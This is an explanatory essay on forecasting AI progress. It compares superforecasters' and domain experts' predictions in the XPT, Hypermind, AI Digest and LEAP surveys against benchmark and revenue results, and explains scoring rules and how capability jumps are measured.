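# Why generalist forecasters underpredict sudden jumps in AI capability

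## What do generalist forecasters do, and what counts as a capability jump?

Superforecasters are people with top accuracy records in earlier forecasting tournaments. In 2022, a group of them gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the world contest for secondary-school students. AI systems reached that level in July 2025.

The forecast came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 with 169 superforecasters and domain experts (people who work on the subject of the question). The experts' forecast for the Olympiad was somewhat better, at 8.6%, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, which covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that now have answers.

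Misses like these are the basis for a broader claim that generalist forecasters, who forecast across many subjects without specialising in the one at hand, underpredict sudden jumps in AI capability. For the claim to be true, the forecasters' errors must tend in one direction and AI capability must have jumped, and either condition could hold without the other.

### How a superforecaster works

The word "superforecaster" comes from the Good Judgment Project, a team that the psychologist Philip Tetlock co-led in a forecasting tournament funded by US intelligence from 2011 to 2015. The project gave the label to the most accurate 2% of its forecasters. Most of the tournament's questions were about world politics.

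Suppose a superforecaster has to estimate the chance that a prime minister will leave office within twelve months (the numbers here are invented). The forecaster starts from a base rate, which is how often such events have happened before. If 10 of 50 comparable leaders left office within a year, the base rate is 20%. This leader depends on a shaky coalition, so the forecaster raises the estimate to 30%. A month later, a coalition partner threatens to walk out. The forecaster judges such threats to be three times as common before a government falls as they are otherwise, and so multiplies the odds by three, from 30:70 to 90:70, or about 56%. At the end of the year, the forecaster gets a score and learns from it.

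Forecasters can update only while a question is open. The XPT closed in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its Olympiad forecast stood unrevised for almost three years. Forecasters also need quick answers to learn from their scores, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes superforecasters as people with a record of accuracy "over short time horizons". Before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) wrote in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that they thought forecasting tournaments a poor fit for existential risk, partly because feedback on accuracy arrives so slowly. A good record on one-year political questions is only indirect evidence of skill on three-year technical ones.

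### Scores, bias and noise

Tournament organisers often grade yes-or-no forecasts with the Brier score, the squared gap between the probability p and the outcome o, where o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (p − o)²

A forecaster who gave 80% to something that happened scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If it had not happened, the score would have been 0.64. Lower scores are better. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25 on each one.

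The logarithmic score depends only on the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. In the version where lower is better, it is minus the natural logarithm of that probability. The same 80% forecast scores −ln(0.8) = 0.22 if the event happens and −ln(0.2) = 1.61 if it does not.

Under both the Brier and logarithmic rules, forecasters do best, on average, by reporting what they believe. Someone who thinks an event is 70% likely and reports q expects a Brier score of 0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q², which is lowest at q = 0.7. The rules differ mostly in how heavily they penalize confident mistakes. If we treat each group's Olympiad figure as a single forecast, the experts' 8.6% gets a Brier score of 0.84 and the superforecasters' 2.3% gets 0.95. A forecast of 0.1% would have scored 0.998, which is only slightly worse. The logarithmic scores for the same three forecasts are 2.45, 3.77 and 6.91,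 and they rise without limit as the probability approaches zero.

Neither score shows whether forecasts were too high or too low. Bias, the average error, does show this, and it is separate from noise, the scatter of the forecasts around their own average. If a model scores 50 on a test and three forecasters had predicted 40, 50 and 60, their errors average zero, so the group has noise but no bias. A second group that predicted 38, 40 and 42 has little noise but was too low by 10 points on average. The mean squared error is the square of the bias plus the variance of the forecasts, which is about 0 + 67 for the first group and 100 + 3 for the second. Averaging many forecasts reduces the noise but not any bias the forecasters share, so if generalists do underpredict AI, recruiting more of them will not fix that.

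### Benchmarks, the time horizon and the ECI

Most forecasting questions about AI capability concern benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI models, usually as the percentage they get right. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, benchmarks tend to reach saturation within one to three years, meaning that the best models all score too high for the test to separate them. Each benchmark also measures only a narrow range of ability, because weaker models score near zero and stronger ones score near 100%. In Epoch AI's data, for example, OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, and 1% on a set of mock exams for an American mathematics competition.

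One of two measures that cover a longer period is the time horizon, from the nonprofit evaluator METR. It is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long a skilled human would need. A time horizon of one hour means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled human an hour. Time horizons have grown exponentially. GPT-4's was 36 times GPT-3's, and GPT-5's was 25 times GPT-4's. Epoch AI found both gains consistent with the longer trend. Analysts therefore plot the logarithm of the time horizon, so that steady doubling appears as a straight line.

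The other is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, set out the method. They assume that each model has a single capability C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, which governs how fast scores rise as models improve. The expected score is then

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

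This is an S-shaped curve. A model whose capability is far below a benchmark's difficulty scores close to zero, one whose capability equals it scores 50%, and one far above it scores close to 100%. Because models are tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks, a computer can estimate all the Cs, Ds and αs together, much as chess ratings compare players who have never played each other.

The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful, and in theory a 10-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on the scale. The index also has the faults of the benchmarks it combines, since developers can tune models to do well on particular ones. A high score does not guarantee that a model can do useful work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave the index's two top-scoring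 models some of Epoch AI's own work tasks, and neither met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

### Three things that people call a jump

Forecasters and commentators use "jump" for at least three different events. The table shows four invented series over five years. In the first, capability rises 10 points every year. The last column gives the scores of models on that same trend on a benchmark with difficulty 125 and slope 0.3.

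| Year | Steady trend | Level jump in year 3 | Slope change after year 2 | Benchmark score on the steady trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0% |
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 1% |
| 2 | 120 | 120 | 120 | 18% |
| 3 | 130 | 150 | 140 | 82% |
| 4 | 140 | 160 | 160 | 99% |
| 5 | 150 | 170 | 180 | 100% |

A level jump is a one-off rise well above the earlier trend, after which progress continues at its old pace. A slope change is a lasting change in the pace. After only one new record, the two can be impossible to tell apart. A forecaster who sees 140 in year 3, where the trend pointed to 130, should expect 150 the next year if this was a level jump and 160 if it was a slope change.

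The last column contains neither. Capability rises by the same 10 points every year, but the score goes from 18% to 82% in a single year because the models pass through the steep part of the curve. This is a smooth trend crossing a threshold, and it looks like a jump to anyone who watches only the benchmark. The answers to yes-or-no questions change even more abruptly, because an AI system one point short of an Olympiad gold medal and a system that solves nothing both count as "no". A forecaster who gets the pace of progress exactly right can still put the date of the gold medal years too late by overestimating how hard the Olympiad is.

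Real cases often mix these. In 1956 the Fairey Delta 2, a British research aircraft, beat the airspeed record by 19 years' worth of earlier progress. The record's average growth then rose from 16 to 129 miles per hour each year, according to AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a collection of historical cases. In AI, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found a level jump and a slope change together on three of the four measures it examined. They came with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI later estimated that the best models' pace on the ECI rose from 6 points a year to 14. In September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out, the old and new trend lines are 4.7 points apart, or about nine months of progress at the old pace. A year later the gap is about 12 points, mostly because of the steeper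 slope. A forecaster who had allowed for the one-off jump but assumed the old pace afterwards would still have predicted well below the actual level.

### Measuring a jump in years

A rise of 30 points means little until we know how long 30 points used to take. AI Impacts therefore measures jumps in years of earlier progress:

extra years = (new score − last record) ÷ earlier yearly rate − years since the last record

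In the table, the level jump takes the record from 120 to 150. At 10 points a year, 30 points is three years of progress. One year has passed since the last record, so the jump is worth two extra years. AI Impacts gives a larger example, in which the record is 600, the rate is 2 units a year, and a new record of 800 is set five years later. That is 100 years of progress in five, or 95 extra years.

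Because of the subtraction at the end, AI Impacts (2019) counts no jump when a field stands still for a century and then makes up all the lost ground at once, even if the change looked dramatic at the time. The group calls a jump substantial if it amounts to at least ten extra years, and large if it amounts to at least a hundred. It calls a jump "robust" if a researcher judges that the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to be a real departure from it.

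The size of a jump depends on what one takes the earlier trend to be. If ship sizes had been growing exponentially, the steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of its time. On a hyperbolic curve, which steepens faster, it was 11 or 13 years ahead, depending on whether one measures tonnage or displacement.

For AI the natural unit is months, and analysts often measure from a fitted trend line instead of from the last record. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, was about seven months ahead of trend on an index of hacking ability, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the general index, a record that Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, described as above the earlier trend for reasoning models. That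 trend, which Epoch AI had fitted to models released up to June, pointed to 168. It rises 14 points a year, so the six-point gap is a lead of about five months. But the trend's 90% prediction interval also reached 174, so the record is at the edge of ordinary scatter and doesn't clearly break the trend, even with a lead of several months.

### What a single miss can show

Any forecaster who gives less than 100% to an event that then happens has, in a sense, underpredicted it, because the signed error p − o (probability minus outcome) is negative. To detect bias, we also have to count the events that did not happen and check whether events given a 10% chance happen more than 10% of the time.

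About one in 43 events given a 2.3% chance should happen. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster gave 2.3% to each of 38 unrelated events, the number of XPT questions that have resolved. The chance that at least one would happen is 1 − 0.977³⁸, or 59%. If we then single out the most surprising result, we will find a shocking miss more often than not, even though the forecaster is unbiased.

The Olympiad result still favours the experts' forecast over the superforecasters' by a factor of 3.7, because the experts had given the outcome a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%. That is a fair reason to shift some trust from the superforecasters to the experts on this kind of question, but it is far too little evidence to settle how either group forecasts AI in general. A handful of similar misses would add less evidence than it seems, because one advance in AI can raise several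 benchmark scores at once, and the misses would then be nearly the same error counted several times.

Superforecasters in the same tournament were too optimistic about climate technology, so general pessimism about new technology does not explain their Olympiad forecast. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. The median superforecaster also expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but they captured 0.01 million. Domain experts were even more optimistic on both questions.

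## How far did the 2021 and 2022 tournaments miss?

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of how the best AI models would score on four benchmarks over the next four years. His research group had built one of them, MATH, from mathematics contest problems. The best model at the time solved 6.9% of them, and few people expected quick progress. In March, the newsletter Import AI (2021) had called MATH "unbeatable" in a headline, and at least one person had told Steinhardt's group that the benchmark was pointless because its problems were far too hard for models.

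### The Hypermind forecasts of 2021

Steinhardt's 60 to 70 forecasters came from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts on many subjects. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool, spread over four questions, one for 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. That came to about $80 per person for each benchmark, or $20 per question, with more money on the later dates. Forecasters entered a probability distribution for each score, so Steinhardt could check both their central estimates and whether the results fell inside their ranges.

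The contest closed at the end of September 2021. Nine months later the first four questions resolved.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Contest mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% | 37.6 too low |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exams, from secondary school to postgraduate level | 57.1% | 67.5% | 10.4 too low |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in video | 73.0% | 75.3% | 2.3 too low |
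| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | Recognising images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% | 3.8 too high |

Two of the four results, on MATH and MMLU, fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges, as Steinhardt reported in *AI forecasting one year in* (2022). Well-calibrated 90% ranges would miss about one result in ten. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that many forecasters thought a MATH score above 20% was extremely unlikely. The forecasters expected the MATH record to rise by about 6 points, but it rose by 43. They overestimated progress only on adversarial CIFAR-10, which measures how well a model resists deliberate attack.

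Timing explains much of the size of the MATH miss. Google released the 50.3% result, from its language model Minerva, on 30 June 2022, the day the question resolved. The previous record was about 7%, so if Steinhardt had set the resolution date one day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high.

But unlucky timing doesn't fully explain the miss, because the forecasts for later dates were also too low. The same forecasters had predicted 21% on MATH for mid-2023, 31% for mid-2024 and 52% for mid-2025, with a range of roughly 40% to 60% for the last figure. The record reached 69.6% by mid-2023 and 94.8% by January 2025, the figure that settled a question Barnett (2021) had posted on the forecasting site Metaculus. The 2021 forecasters were therefore more than 40 points too low for 2025 as well, and a last-minute release doesn't explain that miss.

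In 2021 the generalists expected faster progress than at least one specialist did. Steinhardt wrote then that their forecast of 52% by 2025 was well above what he would have guessed, and that it had made him expect faster progress. His surprise is informative because he worked in the field and his group had written the test.

### Were the forecasters bad, or was the progress surprising?

Steinhardt considered three ways the contest itself might have caused the miss. The prizes were small, so people may not have tried hard. Hypermind's software capped how wide a distribution could be on some questions, which would make forecasters look more certain than they were. The participants may also have lacked the right skills, because professional forecasters mostly practise on geopolitics.

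He then looked at people to whom these excuses applied less. One was Eli Lifland, a forecaster with a strong general record who had published his own predictions. The 50.3% on MATH was even further out in the tail of Lifland's distribution than in the Hypermind average. Lifland replied that with better software he would have put more weight on high scores, but he thought it 90% likely that the MATH result would still have landed above his 95th percentile. He gave a 40% chance that a wider distribution would have brought the MMLU result inside his range. So the software may explain part of the MMLU miss but very little of the MATH miss.

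Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group he chose for its good record and interest in AI. Its members forecast the MATH score for 2026, using different software that did not cap the width of their distributions. They gave only about a one-in-four chance that the score would be above 50% by then, but Minerva passed 50% four years early. Steinhardt concluded that the progress surprised even skilled, well-paid forecasters who knew the subject.

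He suspected that most machine-learning researchers would have done even worse. He had only weak evidence for this, from his own surprise, some hallway conversations, and the remark about the pointless benchmark. No researchers had registered forecasts in advance, and he invited them to do so for the next round.

### The second year

In July 2022, Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023, which he later graded in *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023). The MATH result of 69.6% fell at his 41st percentile, meaning he had given a 41% chance to a lower score, so he had been a little too optimistic. The MMLU result of 86.4% fell at his 66th percentile. Both were comfortably within his range. The combined forecast of Metaculus users was close to his and slightly better.

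He had built his forecasts by listing ways models might improve, such as greater size and better step-by-step reasoning, and estimating how many points each would add. Most of those improvements happened, but he had forgotten that larger models usually train on more data too, which raises scores further.

The Hypermind forecasters could revise until mid-August 2022, a month after Steinhardt published, and they had the previous year's misses as a warning. This time their MATH range contained the result, but they missed badly again on MMLU, where the actual score, from GPT-4, was far outside their distribution. In July their median was 72.5%, and Steinhardt pointed out publicly that combining two existing models would give 74.2%.

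After the second year, Steinhardt reversed his view of experts, who now seemed to do better than generalists. He thought that the experts who register forecasts may be the better ones, and that people take more care over a written number than over a casual remark. Later accounts of the experiment confuse the evidence about experts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats the first year as evidence that AI experts underestimated progress, although no one had collected their forecasts. *The AI Risk Spectrum* attaches Steinhardt's first-year impression, that experts were even further off than forecasters, to the second year's results. A proper comparison of the two groups requires a tournament that recruited both.

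### How the XPT worked

The XPT brought together nearly equal numbers of superforecasters and experts in AI, biological risk, nuclear risk and related subjects. Participants first forecast alone, then joined online teams made up entirely of superforecasters or entirely of experts. The organisers next mixed the two groups so that people who disagreed could try to persuade each other. In the last stage, teams could read another team's arguments. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023).

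The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, to be paid once the answers were known. Participants could not wait until 2100 for a prize, so on distant questions the organisers rewarded them for correctly predicting what other participants would forecast. They also paid for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

Even so, the Forecasting Research Institute found that few people changed their minds. One question asked when a single AI system would meet four demanding criteria, including passing a two-hour Turing test against judges trying to identify the AI. Hadshar (2023) reported in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that the spread of the superforecasters' median answers shrank by 38% over the tournament, while the AI experts' spread grew by 35%. The superforecasters ended with a median of 2060 and the AI experts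 with 2046. Only nine AI experts answered that question, against more than thirty superforecasters, so one or two unusual answers could move the expert figures a good deal.

### What the XPT forecasters gave to the actual results

For three of the tournament's AI questions, forecasters predicted the best scores by 2024 on the benchmarks MATH, MMLU, and QuALITY, which has multiple-choice questions about long passages of text. For a fourth, they predicted the year in which an AI would win Olympiad gold. The Forecasting Research Institute later published the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

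| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The percentages in the table are most naturally read as the probability of a given score or better. Participants gave percentiles rather than the chance of an exact score, and a curve through those percentiles gives the probability of reaching any score. For example, the domain experts' median for MATH in 2024 was 80% and their 95th percentile was 95%, so they gave a 50% chance to a score above 80% and a 5% chance to a score above 95%. On a straight line between those points, a score of 90% or more has a 20% chance.

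On this reading, the figure for a perfect central forecast is 50%, because half the distribution lies above the median. The experts' 43.5% for QuALITY was close to that. Their figures for MATH and MMLU mean that the results were higher than they expected but well within the normal range of forecasting error. The superforecasters' 7.2% for MMLU and 2.3% for the Olympiad are much harder to attribute to chance.

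Fisher's method, a standard way of combining probabilities, gives a rough estimate of how often a well-calibrated forecaster would do this badly. If the four results were independent, such a forecaster would do as badly as the superforecasters about 0.8% of the time, and as badly as the experts about 13% of the time. The real chances are higher, since the four misses are related and the institute chose them partly because they were striking. The evidence that the superforecasters underpredicted progress is still fairly good. The evidence for the experts points the same way but would not convince a sceptic.

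The superforecasters also had a chance to revise their MATH forecast. In the first stage, around July 2022, their 95th percentile for 2024 was 55%, though Minerva had already reached 50.3%. Steinhardt attributed this low forecast to their failure to foresee Minerva, and thought some may have run short of time. The experts may have looked better simply because they had heard about Minerva. By the final stage in October, at least some participants knew about the Hypermind misses, and one wrote that the results were "a warning to not underestimate future progress". The superforecasters raised their forecast, but it was still too low.

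### The Olympiad

The median superforecaster expected an AI to win Olympiad gold in 2035, and the median domain expert in 2030. In July 2025, both Google DeepMind and OpenAI announced that experimental language models had reached the gold-medal standard. OpenAI's model worked under the contestants' conditions, in two sessions of four and a half hours without internet access or other tools. Scientific American reported that three former medallists graded its proofs. The model solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, the minimum for gold.

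Google's model solved the same five. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the year's exam happened to suit AI, because the five problems were no harder than ones AI systems could already solve and the sixth was far beyond any of them. With one more hard problem, both companies would have missed gold, and a forecast of 2.3% for 2025 would have looked sensible. That weakens the Olympiad as evidence about the exact year. It does much less to defend a median forecast of 2035, since harder exams would have had to keep the models from gold for a decade.

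Two AI safety researchers outside the tournament, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, also thought AI was unlikely to win IMO gold by 2025. They made a public bet on it, which Christiano recorded in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. Christiano put the probability at 8%, almost the same as the XPT experts. Yudkowsky, who expected more abrupt progress, said at least 16%. Both researchers and the XPT experts were closer than the superforecasters.

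### The reasons participants gave

Teams wrote up the arguments behind their forecasts, and Hadshar collected those on the questions about advanced AI. These arguments show what participants had in mind during the months when they forecast the benchmarks, but they do not directly explain those forecasts. Hadshar's summary also does not separate the superforecasters' arguments from the experts'.

The most common argument for slow progress was that larger models would not be enough. Several teams expected that AI would need at least one fundamental breakthrough, and one wrote that "current AI research is a dead end for AGI" (artificial general intelligence). Others argued that earlier methods had also improved quickly before they stalled, and that nobody can tell when a method will stall while it is still improving quickly. Some thought models would run out of training data, because most human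 behaviour has never been digitised.

One team also argued that growth in spending on the largest training runs had to slow, because on the existing trend it would reach $200 billion by 2023 or 2024, more than the biggest companies could afford. The superforecasters were similarly cautious. They expected spending on training to grow by 6% to 11% a year, whereas Epoch AI estimated 34% to 91%, according to Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs*. They also expected better algorithms to cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of 1.2 to 1.6 each year, compared with Epoch AI's 1.6 to 4.5. The experts' ranges were only a little higher than the superforecasters' on both measures. Anyone who expects spending to grow and algorithms to improve this slowly will also expect benchmark scores to rise slowly.

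The same assumptions also affected the long-run forecasts. Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher, had built a model of when developers could afford enough computing to train an AI with effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. The model gave about a 46% chance of this happening by 2050 with Cotra's inputs and about 20% with the superforecasters' inputs. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) found that the two sets of inputs differed substantially on hardware costs, spending and algorithms.

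Many participants also distrusted specialists who expected rapid change, citing some 75 years of optimistic predictions about AI, and the futurist Ray Kurzweil's failed ones in particular. But the write-ups also included the opposing case. Teams noted that AI had recently reached milestones sooner than experts predicted, that scaling up existing methods might continue to work, and that the Metaculus forecast date for general AI had moved years earlier within months. One team warned that "the majority of our team might drastically underestimate the near-future advances of AI". The superforecasters had access to the main arguments for faster progress but gave them too little weight.

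### How much the two tournaments add up to

Both tournaments used MATH and MMLU, and GPT-4's success counts against both groups of forecasters, so the tournaments are not fully independent tests. But the Hypermind group forecast before Minerva, when a jump on MATH would have been hard for anyone to foresee. The XPT closed four months after Minerva, and its superforecasters' predictions were still too low.

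The XPT also gives the fairer comparison between generalists and specialists, because both groups answered the same questions under the same rules. The experts gave each of the four AI outcomes two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Across all 38 resolved questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, with no statistically significant difference, so the experts' advantage was specific to AI. The experts also underestimated AI progress, but by less. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found the same order in forecasts of the 18 months to October 2026.

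## Have forecasts made since late 2024 done better?

Some forecasts have been very accurate. At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked people to predict where AI would stand a year later. On two of the survey's five benchmarks, the median forecast was almost exactly right.

### The AI Digest survey

AI Digest ran the survey from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 with the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, and 421 people responded. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) sets out the questions and the early answers. Lifland's own prediction for MATH had missed in 2022. Epoch AI helped grade the forecasts after 2025 ended.

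| Question for the end of 2025 | Starting figure | Median forecast | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.03 too low |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.7 points too low |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 7.1 points too high |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 12.6 points too low |
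| Cybench (tasks from professional hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 20 points too low |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | $14.4 billion too low |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 1.4 points too high |

A RE-Bench score of 0 matches the starting code's performance, and a score of 1 matches that of a human expert's reference solution. The result comes from one model, Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the seven tasks, so a stronger model might have made the forecast look too low.

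Respondents could also give an 80% range for each answer, and more than a third did. Averaged over the seven questions, about 77% of those ranges contained the result. That is close to the 80% expected with good calibration, and much better than the Hypermind group did in its first year.

The accuracy on FrontierMath was partly luck. In late December, while the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 reasoning model and reported that it solved about a quarter of the problems, up from a previous record of 2%. The median forecast made before the announcement was about 30 points below the eventual result, and o3 passed that forecast for the end of 2025 before 2024 was over. The median forecast made afterwards was about 10 points too high. The overall median of 40% fell between the two. Respondents did not foresee the jump, but those who knew about it forecast the following year fairly well.

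Epoch AI read respondents' written explanations and found two likely reasons their Cybench forecasts were too low. Some respondents called the benchmark hard without extrapolating from earlier scores. Many also expected AI developers not to disclose high scores, because a model that does well on Cybench might also be good at real cyberattacks. Forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were too high partly because respondents relied on the sensible rule that scores tend to climb quickly to saturation once they start rising.

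### Who the respondents were

AI Digest recruited respondents mostly through its newsletter and X account. Of the respondents, 73% reported professional or academic experience in AI, though four in five of those had five years or less. Half of all respondents expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Three quarters gave at least a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

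These people followed the field closely, and they forecast most benchmarks a year ahead without a large bias. They were not generalists, so their success does not show that generalists have stopped underpredicting AI. Optimism alone does not seem to explain their success in a year of fast progress. The respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored slightly worse on the benchmarks than those who expected them later, though the difference was small enough to be chance.

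Their worst miss was on annualised revenue, which is the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. Epoch AI checked whether people had mistaken it for the year's total, but of 33 written explanations, nine clearly used the annualised figure and only two clearly used the total. The starting figure was also out of date, but that explains only part of the miss. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, which would have brought it to $19.2 billion at most, even from the corrected figure of $6.4 billion. It actually grew 4.8-fold, and only 58% of the respondents' 80% ranges contained the result.

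The survey also asked whether OpenAI would report higher risk levels for its models by the end of 2025. The median respondent gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity and 65% for the models' ability to act autonomously, and both happened. The median was 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Epoch AI counts that as having happened too, because GPT-5.2 seems able to give non-experts meaningful help. The grading is debatable, since OpenAI replaced its risk framework in April 2025, and Binksmith and colleagues planned at that point to leave the question unresolved.

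### The LEAP panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a better test of generalists because, like the XPT, it includes superforecasters as well as experts. The Forecasting Research Institute began its monthly surveys in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a panel of 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public.

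The 339 experts consist of 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers, so fewer than half build or study AI systems for a living. Twenty of the industry members worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between the four groups' forecasts, so the mix of professions seems to matter little.

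Invitees chose whether to take part, which could have skewed the panel. Staff of the leading AI developers were 18% of those invited but 8% of those who answered. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many members worry about AI risk, were 14% of those invited and 28% of those who answered. The institute weights the answers to correct for this, which barely changes the results.

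The institute pays members for taking part and rewards accuracy on questions that resolve soon enough. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first surveys, and the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes. XPT participants had spent far longer, so LEAP's forecasts are closer to considered first impressions.

### LEAP's forecasts against results

Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, scored several of its forecasts in October 2026. The table combines his results with those the institute has published.

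| Question | Median forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Experts: 75% by the end of 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), difficult programming problems | Experts: 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 | At least 33% by the end of 2025 |
| Share of US work hours in which people use generative AI | About 4% at the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion at the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
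| Time horizon at 80% success | Experts: 3.4 hours by the end of 2026; superforecasters: 3.5; public: 3 | 3 hours 6 minutes by May 2026 |

On FrontierMath, AI passed the experts' forecast for 2030 more than four years early. Only 23% of the experts had expected the best score to reach 90% by 2030. The public's median forecast was lower than the experts', at 50%. The record reached 40% by the end of 2025. Todd's nearest-term forecast had been 32%, which he describes as more bullish than most, so the panel's near-term forecasts were probably lower than the 40% that AI Digest's respondents had predicted months earlier for the end of 2025.

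The programming forecast failed almost at once. The Forecasting Research Institute collected it between 20 November and 20 December 2025. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 reached 33%, the score experts had forecast for 2030. Todd puts the record at the end of 2025 at 53%. But the test had only 15 problems, so each was worth almost 7 percentage points. Before GPT-5.2, the four leading models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 solved five, which is clear progress but less dramatic than a rise from 7% to 33% suggests.

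The forecast for work hours has a different fault. The institute had told panelists that people used generative AI in about 2% of US work hours, a figure from an early version of a study. A later revision of the study put the November 2024 figure in a range with a midpoint of 4.1%. Panelists who answered 4% were therefore expecting use to double in about a year. If the 5.7% result is comparable with the revised estimate, use grew by about 40%, so these panelists overestimated growth even though their forecast was too low.

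By July, revenue had already passed superforecasters' forecast for the end of 2026. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress that Lifland co-wrote, also underestimated revenue. In the scenario, the largest AI company has annual revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. Todd forecast revenue of $225 billion for the leading developers at the end of 2026, but he now thinks that may be too high.

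These results may make the panel look more biased than it is, because a forecast for 2030 can prove too low at any time but can't prove too high until 2030 is over. The median expert also expected driverless cars to provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips in 2030, up from about 0.3% at the end of 2024, which could easily turn out too high. Among the forecasts we can already judge, most panelists were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment. The panel's underpredictions so far have mostly been about benchmarks and revenue.

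Todd gives two reasons his forecasts were too low. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also hadn't appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can represent as much progress as a later rise from 10% to 20%. He corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and says his forecasts were more accurate after that.

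### Superforecasters become the faster group

In LEAP's early surveys, superforecasters and experts mostly agreed, and where they differed, the experts usually expected more progress. For driverless ride-hailing in 2030, for example, the superforecasters' median was 8% and the experts' was 20%. The exceptions included AI-discovered drugs, which superforecasters expected to bring in 45% of the sales of newly approved drugs by 2040, compared with the experts' 25%.

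By the eighth survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, superforecasters had come to predict earlier dates than the experts on some central questions about AI capability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives median dates for a model that succeeds on 80% of eight-hour software tasks of 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. The institute also asked when most panelists would agree that artificial general intelligence exists, defined roughly as a system that outperforms top professionals at almost all non-physical work at an affordable cost. Superforecasters who assumed this would happen before 2100 gave a median of 2047, compared with 2050 for the experts.

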